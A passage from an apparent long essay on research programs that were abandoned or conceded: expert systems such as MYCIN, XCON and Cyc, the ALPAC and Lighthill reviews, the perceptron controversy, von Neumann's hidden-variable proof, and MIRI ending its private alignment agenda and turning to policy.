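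The rules came from interviews. A specialist explained a piece of medical reasoning in English, and a programmer, later called a *knowledge engineer*, translated it into code. They tried the program on real cases and used its mistakes to decide which rules to add or change. According to van Melle, experts new to the system often had trouble with its backward reasoning, though some felt that writing rules had made their decisions more consistent.

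### A high score and no patients

MYCIN did well in a blinded test, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues describe in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

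The raters judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, the original treatments scored 57.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN also covered every organism that turned out to be treatable, as did three of the five specialists.

Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. Its lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80. But the test is good evidence that MYCIN could prescribe about as well as the specialists from a written summary. The test did not examine whether a busy doctor could use the program.

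*Major Lessons from This Work* reports that MYCIN's developers had intended it for hospitals and private practice, but nobody put it into clinical use. It covered only a few kinds of infection. A consultation took fifty or more questions, and the doctor had to type in facts already in the patient's notes. It also ran on a large research computer that few hospitals could have afforded. Yu and colleagues had left cost, legal liability and acceptance by doctors for later work. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that does it well saves little time.

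The inference engine outlasted the medical rules. The Stanford group removed the rules and released the rest as EMYCIN, to which others could add their own knowledge. Wyatt, a researcher at University College London, credits this release with prompting widespread experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s.

### What XCON cost to maintain

The most famous commercial expert system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital built its computers to order from a long list of components. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. By the late 1980s Digital estimated that XCON was saving it about $40 million a year.

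XCON started with about 750 rules and had 6,200 by 1987. Digital kept changing its products, so its staff had to change about half the rules every year. At a 2018 meeting of pioneers, Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, said this work cost $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars (transcript in Computer History Museum, *AI*, 2018). That is roughly $870 for each changed rule, but only about a fifteenth of the reported savings.

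XCON was worth its upkeep to Digital because it saved the company $40 million a year. Few other companies made a single kind of decision often enough for a program to save them that much, and a smaller business whose products changed as often would have faced many of the same costs.

In a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, a reader who helped move XCON from the university to Digital recalls that its rules were hard to change. They were supposed to be easy to change because each was a separate piece of knowledge, but when McDermott interviewed an expert and added the new rules, the program would go into an endless loop. Finding the cause took hours, and then the next loop appeared. The developers eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a set order, although the inference engine was supposed to choose the best rule by itself. Some of the hardest parts of the task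 ended up in ordinary code outside the rules. This is one person's memory, but it helps explain the cost of maintenance.

### Why the method did not spread

Researchers called the difficulty of getting rules out of specialists the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. In 1987 Feigenbaum asked the president of Fujitsu Laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what to tell Americans about Japan's experience with expert systems. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Interviews were slow and relied on specialists already having the rules in their heads. But much of what specialists do comes from practice, and the reasons they give afterwards may leave out what guided them.

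*Brittleness* is a different problem. An expert system could perform well on the cases its rules covered and then give absurd answers just outside them, with no indication that the rules no longer applied. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who spent most of his career on this problem, liked to say that a medical program asked about a rusty car might diagnose measles. Better interviews with specialists would not have prevented this, because specialists don't think to mention common knowledge, such as the fact that cars don't get diseases.

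Even a program with every rule it needed would have gone out of date. In one of MYCIN's test cases, the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. Paul Harmon, who edited a newsletter on the industry, told the 2018 meeting that a company's knowledge base would fall behind within a year or two unless people kept updating it. Somebody had to pay for the updates for as long as the program was in use.

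Learning rules automatically from examples might have eased the bottleneck, but an expert system also needed common sense to avoid brittleness and a permanent staff to keep it current. Many companies bought only a *shell*, an inference engine without rules, and had to find the knowledge themselves. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum said in 2018.

### The money moves elsewhere

*Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reproduces a 1985 forecast that the AI industry would grow from $719 million that year to more than $4.2 billion in 1990. Computers were the largest item in the forecast. Researchers wrote most AI programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary machines, so companies built workstations designed for it.

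*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) traces what happened to these Lisp machines. Sales reached $200 million in 1986, and Symbolics had 58% of the market. But ordinary workstations were improving quickly and could also run Lisp. A Symbolics machine was more productive than its rival from Sun Microsystems but cost about twice as much. Symbolics' prices fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, Texas Instruments dropped its model in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

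IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* blames the crash in expert systems on this dependence on special hardware. That can't be the whole explanation, because, as Harmon pointed out in 2018, companies selling expert-system tools for personal computers and mainframes lost their market at about the same time. Brad Allen, who had worked at the software company Inference, recalled that early sales of a million dollars a month came from organisations trying out the technology. Afterwards, many decided that the technology was too expensive or that they could build their own.

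Government programs ended just as quietly. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started the Strategic Computing Initiative. It spent about $1 billion over ten years on faster computers and on AI for uses such as a driverless vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that AI was close to a breakthrough and cut funding for it. DARPA shifted its attention to high-performance computing, and by 1993 the initiative had gradually wound down.

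Brian McCune remembered taking part in a 1989 discussion about whether to end DARPA's AI funding altogether. Somebody argued that a single logistics program had saved the Defense Department enough to pay for 25 years of AI research, and the funding continued. Because DARPA could justify the whole field by its best application, it had little need to say which of the original goals it had dropped.

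The Japanese government's Fifth Generation project, which had helped DARPA argue for its funding, ran from 1982 to 1992. Its planners had described computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The project built machines with hundreds of processors that ran logical inferences in parallel, but commercial computers had become much faster and companies showed little interest. The ministry in charge gave the software away, and a small follow-up project ended in 1995.

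Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, said that outsiders had exaggerated its aims and then blamed it for missing them. The project's working goals had indeed become narrower than those in its early publicity. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had set a ten-year limit at the start, so it never had to decide to stop the project or say whether the larger ambition had failed. A fixed end date stops the spending, but people can judge whether a project succeeded only if someone has also defined success beforehand.

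### The view from the workshops

Brian Gaines, a computer scientist in Calgary, worked in the field through its rise and decline. In 1986 he and John Boose organised a workshop on knowledge acquisition for about 40 specialists and received 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. By 2000 the workshop series and its offshoots in Europe and Asia had held 30 meetings and produced over 1,000 papers.

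In the fifteenth year of the series, Gaines compared what he and his colleagues had expected with what had happened. The market forecast in 1985 had not appeared. The exhibition halls at the main AI conferences had virtually disappeared. An online list of more than 60 expert-system products had not been updated since 1997, and most of the companies on it no longer existed. He wrote that the large-scale transfer of expertise from people to computers that had excited industry "has failed to materialize".

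In 1982 he chaired a British workshop on whether to fund expert systems in response to the Japanese project. He remembered eminent psychologists there explaining to enthusiastic computer scientists why modelling human expertise was unlikely to work. By 2000 he largely agreed with them. He argued that an interviewer can't extract expertise from people, because they act from a feel for the situation that no list of rules fully captures.

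But Gaines did not recommend giving up. He said the field was as exciting and rewarding as it had been twenty years earlier, and suggested new ways to represent expertise. He met Lakatos's standard by publishing the failures along with the successes. However, he did so long after the field had lost its funding, in a talk to people already committed to the subject. The next year, a conference on "knowledge capture" replaced the Canadian workshops.

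Other survivors changed their names too. Senator writes that after a boom collapses, research proposals avoid the term "AI" and use phrases such as "decision support". Companies that had sold expert-system shells began selling tools for "business rules" or object-oriented programming. Senator also counted paper titles at two American conferences. Expert systems disappeared from the titles at the main research conference in the years after 1989, but at its sister conference on working applications, "expert" still appeared in 8 of 21 titles in 1991 and 4 of 18 in 1996. Researchers seem to have abandoned the subject before its users did.

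### Cyc carries on

Lenat drew the opposite lesson from the brittleness of expert systems. He thought they failed because they lacked common sense, so in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down what everyone knows, such as that people cannot be in two places at once. He expected people to enter knowledge by hand for about ten years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

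IEEE Spectrum reports that by 2017 Cyc had 24.5 million rules, nearly a hundred times the estimate, and was nowhere near general intelligence. Estimates put the total effort at about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Cyc never became able to take over its own education. It did become a working product. DARPA used it as the core of several research projects, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold it for tasks such as answering medical researchers' questions about patient records. But Cycorp published few tests that would let outsiders compare Cyc with other methods.

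Cyc survived partly because Lenat kept it small and secured reliable funding. At the 2018 meeting a colleague, Peter Friedland, suggested that Lenat had wanted to last long enough to find out whether he was right, and Lenat agreed. Lenat thought the other companies had tried to sell to industry too early and should first have used expert systems to build better tools for making expert systems.

Lenat died in August 2023. In a paper posted that summer with the psychologist Gary Marcus, he argued that language models are fluent but can't be trusted to reason correctly. He proposed combining them with a system like Cyc, so that a model could suggest new knowledge and Cyc could check the reasoning. The proposal dropped the idea that people would have to enter most of the knowledge, but kept the claim that trustworthy reasoning needs explicit rules.

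Language models have since made it hard to defend Cyc's original approach. They answer most everyday questions of the kind Cyc was meant to handle, although nobody entered their common-sense knowledge by hand. The problem Lenat identified was real and turned out to be tractable by another method. Senator points out a drawback of that method. A language model's knowledge is spread over a vast number of numerical weights that people can hardly examine, while MYCIN could show a doctor the rule behind each of its questions.

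### The case that expert systems succeeded

Many of the pioneers deny that expert systems failed. Gaines cites the British AI researcher Donald Michie, who observed that people stop calling a technique "intelligent" once they understand it. The technique then becomes ordinary software, which Gaines calls "a sign of achievement not failure". Feigenbaum recalled that some employees of the database company Oracle came to one of his tutorials in the mid-1980s. By the afternoon coffee break, they had decided they could put rules into their own product and did not need his companies.

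Plenty of evidence supports this view. Banks use rules to approve loans and flag suspicious payments, and tax programs apply rules to their users' answers. Some systems even did what the early enthusiasts had promised. At the drug company Eli Lilly, an expert system took over part of a fermentation specialist's job and saved him 40 hours a month. Teknowledge, which Feigenbaum co-founded, helped build a program to detect fraud and mismanagement at car dealerships, a skill that only two of the client's employees had. Before the program's release, the client tested it on the accounts of a dealership whose bankruptcy had just cost $8 million. According to a former Teknowledge manager, it would have detected the problem about a year before the collapse.

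Harmon's description of the business-rules trade shows the limits of this defence. Its customers are mostly banks and government agencies, and most of their rules come from existing manuals and regulations. Using these written rules is far easier than interviewing a specialist, and it avoids the knowledge acquisition bottleneck completely. Gaines likewise found that rules worked best where an organisation imposes them on its staff. The inference engine did become ordinary software, but the plan that had attracted the investors, to copy specialists' judgement into computers on a large scale, did not work.

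The pioneers have never agreed on what went wrong. At the 2018 meeting they blamed poor chief executives, tools that were too complicated, the lack of common standards, and corporate computing departments that refused to try anything new. When the moderator asked whether the market had been too small, Harmon thought so, but Lenat replied, "No, of course not."

An official inquiry might have forced them to agree on more, but it could also have done damage. The Lighthill report of 1973 had turned British funders against AI in general. With no such report on expert systems, useful techniques passed into other products and Lenat could continue his work. But nobody had the job of collecting what the failed projects had learned. Peter Hart's company Syntelligence spent years building expert systems for financial decisions. According to a historian who had spoken to Hart, what the company had learned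 never got back to the universities after its sale, and later developers had to work much of it out again.

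## Mistaken concessions: machine translation, British AI and perceptrons

Critics of machine translation, British AI and early neural networks put their verdicts in writing, whereas nobody issued an official verdict on expert systems. The critics were mostly right about the systems they examined, but funders and other researchers then gave up on much more than those systems, sometimes with the critics' encouragement.

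### The committee on machine translation

By 1963 the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for about ten years of research on machine translation, mostly from Russian. They wanted independent advice, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, chaired it. The other members who stayed to the end were the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation.

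ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) counted a translation as machine translation only if nobody had to edit it. By that definition, no one had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text. Georgetown University's project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but people had to correct it. The corrected version took slightly longer to produce than an ordinary translation and cost more. The committee also printed passages from four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One translation listed "the maritime piglets" among the laboratory animals, a word-for-word rendering of the Russian for guinea pigs.

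A separate study had measured how well people could read the Air Force system's output, raw and edited. The table shows how much worse they did than people who read human translations of the same documents.

| Text | Less accurate | Slower | Lower comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

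The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, not counting overhead or equipment. Its own translators cost $40 and outside contractors $33. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used freelancers, charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and experts judged its text to be better. Hutchins (2014), a historian of the field, sums up the committee's finding as "twice as expensive". That is true compared with the freelancers, but machine translation was slightly cheaper than the Air Force's own staff.

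The machine system was also slow. It took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, or 44 if it was urgent, while the freelancers' office guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the delay came from editing, layout and queues between the steps, and little came from the computer itself.

The committee also could not find anyone who needed machine translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service. The freelancers' office had 4,000 people under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation and had already spent $20 million trying to automate it.

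### What funders took from the report

These figures showed that the existing systems were not worth their cost. The committee went further and wrote that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It had consulted Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Yngve was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. But he thought it would require basic knowledge that nobody had, because a machine would have to understand what it was translating, and it was "anybody's guess" how long that would take.

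ALPAC wanted the research to continue. It recommended that the government support computational linguistics as a science, including experiments in translation, and judge the work by its scientific merit. It also recommended practical ways to make human translation faster and cheaper. The German armed forces' translation agency, for example, had a computer print a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In a small experiment, translators without this glossary took 66% longer on average.

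Harvey Brooks, who chaired the academy committee that reviewed the report, saw that people might read it as a reason to stop everything. He had Pierce write a statement, printed at the front, asking for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. Spending on machine translation and closely related work had averaged about $2 million a year, so Pierce was asking for more money, but for a different purpose.

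The warning had little effect. Hutchins (2001) writes in *Machine translation over fifty years* that the report virtually ended US research on machine translation for more than a decade. Hutchins (1996) puts the gap in substantial funding at about twenty years and adds that the public came to think the problem was hopeless. Some work survived, though: Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found projects at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA, and the translation company Pangeanic mentions another at Wayne State University. Nelson also wrote that "the bloom is now off the rose", which suggests that enthusiasm was fading anyway.

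In the 1970s a Canadian system began translating weather forecasts, and the European Commission bought a system descended from the Georgetown work. Around 1990 a group at IBM took a different approach, with a program that learned from millions of sentences the Canadian Parliament had published in both English and French, and calculated which translations were most probable. Neural networks replaced most such systems after 2016. In 2026 anyone with a phone can get an instant and usually accurate translation between major languages. Translations are worse for languages with little written text to learn from, and careful users still have a person check contracts, medical instructions and literature.

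### Lighthill's two months

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university research, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI, and the University of Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading about the field and consulting researchers.

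The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divides AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** programs for practical tasks, such as recognising speech or assembling products.
- **B, building robots:** machines and programs that imitate human abilities such as seeing, conversing or playing chess, without doing a useful job. Its supporters expected this work to link the other two categories.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** models that help to explain how people and animals think, see and move.

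Lighthill thought A and C had made respectable but disappointing progress. He thought B had largely failed, and since B was supposed to hold the field together, he doubted that AI was a single field. He expected the successful parts to join neighbouring subjects such as engineering and psychology over the next 25 years, while B gradually lost prestige and money.

His main explanation for the disappointments was the *combinatorial explosion*, in which the number of possibilities grows much faster than the size of the problem. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves, five by each player, means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. A computer that examined a million sequences per second, far more than any machine of the time could manage, would need about 87 years. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead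 in the same time.

Lighthill saw the same difficulty in programs that tried to prove theorems or solve any kind of problem. He found that programs did well only when programmers had built in detailed knowledge of one subject, and he credited the intelligence to the programmers. For machine translation, he relied on ALPAC's conclusion, which he said later developments had not undermined. When a council was deciding whether to give up on British AI, its evidence therefore included an American concession.

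### The replies

The council published the report alongside several responses. Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had read the work of leading American researchers but had not asked for their views, although the United States supported at least twenty times as much work as Britain. He also rejected the description of category B. He argued that AI researchers built robots to test theories of intelligence, just as aeronautical engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of flight. In his view, the theory connected A and C, and it was still primitive.

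John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made a similar objection from Stanford. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he wrote that the three categories left out the field's main scientific aim, to study how to represent information and solve problems, whether in a person, an animal or a machine. He added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed many of their methods to reduce it.

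In chess, for example, a player who has found one good move can reject another as soon as they see a single strong reply to it, without studying the remaining replies. *Alpha-beta pruning*, which Michie listed among the field's achievements, applies this reasoning throughout the search and always reaches the same decision as a full search. If the program tries the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 105 million of the 2.8 × 10¹⁵ sequences. At a million a second, that takes under two minutes instead of 87 years. The number of sequences still grows explosively with depth, but the program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

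Both sides conceded a good deal. McCarthy thought AI had been "only moderately successful" and criticised colleagues who announced that a program had done something new without explaining how it worked. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wanted category B to stand for "basic" research and thought the other categories would suffer without it. But he also said much of the British work was about seven years behind that of the leading American laboratories, which Michie disputed.

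Lighthill made no detailed proposals about funding, but according to the introduction to an online edition of his report, it caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a large program began only in 1982, after Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed the British government.

Lighthill was right not to believe the respected scientists who wrote to him that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. But he was wrong to think that recognising handwriting was completely out of reach, since in the 1990s American banks were using neural networks to read cheques. His larger mistake was to expect AI to advance mainly by splitting into specialities. The most capable systems of 2026 are general, and the same model can translate, write software and solve mathematical problems. Lighthill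 had refused to base any decision on speculation about the years after 2000, so research that needed longer could not have passed his test.

### Four inequalities

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the *perceptron*, an early neural network, with money from the US Navy. Its simplest form is a single *threshold unit*, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. After each mistake, a learning rule adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer. Rosenblatt showed that this rule always finds suitable weights after a finite number of corrections, if any exist.

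For some simple tasks, they don't. *Exclusive-or* is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit with weights a and b and threshold t could do this. Then four inequalities would have to hold:

- With inputs 0 and 0 the output is 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- With inputs 1 and 0 the output is 1, so a > t.
- With inputs 0 and 1 the output is 1, so b > t.
- With inputs 1 and 1 the output is 0, so a + b ≤ t.

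Adding the two middle lines gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the last line, so no such weights exist for training to find.

Two layers are enough to solve the problem. The first layer has two units, and each adds the two inputs with weights of 1. The first unit has a threshold of 0.5, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The second has a threshold of 1.5, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. A unit in the second layer subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and outputs 1 if the difference is above 0.5.

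| Inputs | At least one | Both | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved much more general results in *Perceptrons* (1969). They studied machines in which fixed units each examine part of an image and a single trainable unit combines their outputs. Such a machine can tell whether an image contains an odd number of black points only if at least one fixed unit examines every point, which defeats the purpose of dividing up the work. Telling whether a figure is in one piece also requires units that examine more and more points as the image grows.

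These theorems are correct, but they apply only to machines with one trainable layer. Minsky and Papert also wrote that extending the approach to more layers would probably be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Many later readers treated the judgement as part of the proof.

### Did the book end neural network research?

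Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that they had known about the flaw in perceptrons for years before *Perceptrons*, the book usually said to have revealed it and made researchers give up. In a 1961 review article, J. K. Hawkins had already used exclusive-or as an example. Hawkins pointed out that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but that nobody knew how to train the layers in between. Training those layers was one of fifteen unsolved problems that Rosenblatt listed in 1962.

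The difficulty was working out which weights had caused an error. When a single unit makes a mistake, the learning rule specifies which weights to change. In a network with two trainable layers, the error might come from any unit in the first layer, and the correct output for those units is unknown. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford, one of the leading groups, worked on this for years. "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded," he told Olazaran. By the mid-1960s, several years before the book came out, the group had given up. Widrow was having more success using the single-layer method to make antennas that ignored interference, and he left neural networks.

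But Minsky and Papert had been making their case for much longer than that. Minsky had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s, and the two decided to write a book in about 1963. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind their research and said they believed work on neural networks was wasting money and effort. Charles Rosen, who led a neural network project at the Stanford Research Institute, remembered that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Rosen's group also moved to the kind of AI Minsky favoured, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Rosenblatt, the perceptron's best advocate, died in a boating accident in 1971.

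In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the familiar story took hold because symbolic AI had come to dominate the field and its funding. On this evidence, *Perceptrons* gave people who had already turned away from neural networks a respectable reason not to return, and it probably discouraged newcomers, but it did not start the decline.

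The training problem was solvable. A threshold unit switches abruptly, so a small change to a weight in the first layer usually has no effect on the output and doesn't show which change would help. If the unit's output rises along a smooth curve, every small change has some effect on the final error. Calculus then gives the size and direction of each effect, working back from the output one layer at a time. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised this method, *backpropagation*, in 1986, and exclusive-or was one of their test problems. All the leading AI systems in 2026, including those that translate, are based on neural networks trained by backpropagation.

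### Von Neumann's extra assumption

John von Neumann gave up on Hilbert's program within three months of hearing Gödel, but one of his own proofs misled physicists for decades. Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of different results. Some physicists suspected that particles have further properties, called *hidden variables*, that determine each result in advance. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that no hidden-variable theory could agree with quantum mechanics.

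He assumed that the average of A + B always equals the average of A plus the average of B. This is true in quantum mechanics, but he also applied it to an imagined group of particles whose hidden variables are all the same. Every particle in that group would give the same result for a given measurement, so each result would equal the average, and the rule would require the individual results to add up too.

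In 1966 the physicist John Bell used an example that shows why this assumption is too strong. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin in any direction gives either +1 or −1. Let X and Y be the spins in two directions at right angles, and D the spin in the direction halfway between them. According to quantum mechanics, X + Y equals √2 times D. If this held for individual results, two numbers that are each +1 or −1 would have to add up to √2 or −√2. They can only add up to 2, 0 or −2, so von Neumann's conclusion follows from his assumption.

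But nobody can measure X, Y and D together on the same electron, because each needs the magnet at a different angle, so only the averages have to add up. For electrons that always give D = 1, X and Y each average about 0.71, and the two averages add up to √2. A hidden-variable theory can produce these averages without making the individual results add up.

The mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann had identified this assumption as the weak point in 1935, in a philosophical journal that few physicists read. In 1952 David Bohm constructed a hidden-variable theory that made the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Bell, who later wrote that he "saw the impossible done", returned to the proof and publicly explained its flaw. The philosopher Jeffrey Bub has since argued that von Neumann meant to exclude only a limited class of theories and that his readers overstated the result. Physicists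 also had other reasons to lose interest. Louis de Broglie had proposed a theory much like Bohm's in 1927 and dropped it after criticism, before von Neumann's book appeared.

### What the reviewers could have known

In each case, people applied a result about certain systems or theories to a whole approach. They treated the poor translations of 1965 as evidence against machine translation in general, and theorems about networks with one trainable layer as a reason to avoid networks with several.

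Careful readers of the two mathematical results could have noticed this at the time. Hermann found von Neumann's questionable assumption within three years. Anyone who had read Hawkins's article knew that networks with more layers could do what a single layer could not, and that the obstacle was the lack of a training method. Nobody had proved that such a method was impossible, and engineers planning rocket flights in the early 1960s were already using the same kind of backward calculation. Readers of *Perceptrons* could therefore have known that the question was open, though not that a method would be found or that computers would become fast enough to make it useful.

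ALPAC and Lighthill had a harder job, because they had to predict how quickly a field would advance. No one on ALPAC could have been expected to foresee translation programs that learned from millions of sentences. In his statement, Pierce even came close to part of the answer when he warned that small-scale experiments had been "seriously deceptive" and that researchers needed large dictionaries and collections of text. As Michie said, Lighthill could have asked the Americans for their opinions, but that might not have changed his mind, since even McCarthy could not say when a program would play chess at master level.

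The committee's misjudgement of demand was more avoidable. It estimated the need for translation from what customers were buying at the prices human translators charged. It knew of one program that offered free translations and received five times as many requests as it could meet, but it dismissed this, reasoning that demand for almost anything free is "insatiable". A successful machine, however, would make translation nearly free. Most of what computers translate today, such as web pages and private messages, is text that nobody would have paid a person to translate.

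The harm these concessions did is harder to judge. Machine translation eventually worked well through methods other than the hand-written rules that ALPAC examined, so another ten years of full funding might have been the opposite error of persisting too long. The delay is easier to see with neural networks, because the abandoned approach later succeeded. Paul Werbos described the essentials of backpropagation in his 1974 Harvard thesis, but the few people still working on neural networks did not take it up.

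## Alignment organisations that ended their own agendas

The organisations that do or fund alignment research have mostly decided for themselves when to stop, whereas outside reviewers judged machine translation and British AI. Three of these organisations ended an agenda between 2020 and 2025, and only the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, said that its research had failed.

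### MIRI's private research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to create AI smarter than people as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on *agent foundations*, a mathematical study of questions such as how a system can reason about a world that it is part of.

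In 2017 MIRI added a second line of work, which its executive director, Nate Soares, described in *2018 Update* (2018). Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. This produces capable systems, but nobody designs their internal reasoning, and it is hard to inspect. MIRI wanted an equally general method for building systems that people could understand from the start. Its staff would test their ideas by writing software, so MIRI could speed up the work by hiring engineers, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician. According to Soares, nobody involved expected the research to reach a dead end soon, and some hoped it would lead to solutions for all the basic problems of alignment.

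Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For instance, a student today can think clearly about infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. Soares admitted that people would have to recognise such progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations to support them. That made it hard for anyone outside MIRI to tell whether the research was going well.

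MIRI then made its work even harder to judge from outside by keeping most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them. Soares explained that insights about alignment might also help others build more powerful AI, and that researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. He also said that MIRI would get less outside criticism and find it harder to recruit, and that donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved support. Lakatos wanted scientists in struggling programs to keep an honest public record, but this policy left MIRI with little to put in one.

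In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult or the theory was wrong. Part of his reason was that very capable AI may arrive soon, in which case, he argued, researchers making slow progress should give up and try something with a real chance of finishing in time. Some colleagues still believed in the theory and kept trying to rescue the project, while others left or moved to different research.

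This concession was unusually frank. The agenda had grown out of ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, so two of its originators were giving up on their own work. They did so three years after it began, and no outsider was in a position to demand it. MIRI's finances also made frankness easier, since it had received about $6.4 million in donations that year and was not planning a winter fundraiser.

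But the technical work stayed private, so nobody outside the organisation could tell which of Soares's three explanations was right. Another group could spend years on a similar idea and fail for the same reason. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers, by contrast, published the experiments that led them to change direction in 2025.

### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan, while continuing both lines of research on a smaller scale. The latest language models were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and politicians and the public were more willing to listen. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It now thought the whole field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, so it would campaign for an international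 agreement to halt work on AI smarter than people. MIRI thought this was also very unlikely to succeed, but knew of no plan with better odds.

The 2020 claim was about a single project, and the people who made it had seen all the results. The 2024 claim covered research by many other groups and depended on a forecast of how soon very capable AI would arrive. In a late 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was nine years. Another reason for Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism was their view that people should not attempt the technical problem until they had found ways to make themselves more intelligent.

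MIRI's announcement included a dissent from the new priorities by a staff member, Lisa Thiergart. She supported some work on policy but thought research was what MIRI could do best in the longer run. She did not expect much success with regulation in the next one to three years. She wanted technical arguments that would persuade government advisers and AI companies, and research on how to write safety standards. MIRI published both its conclusion and a colleague's reasons for doubting it, whereas von Neumann had kept his verdict on Hilbert's program out of print.

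One commenter raised a more basic objection. Perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the core problem, and many of them shared the same assumptions, so the commenter thought their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The commenter compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists who searched for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas of special relativity, but they were too attached to the old notions of space and time to complete the theory. Another commenter, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, thought MIRI had once been overconfident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably overconfident about how hard alignment was.

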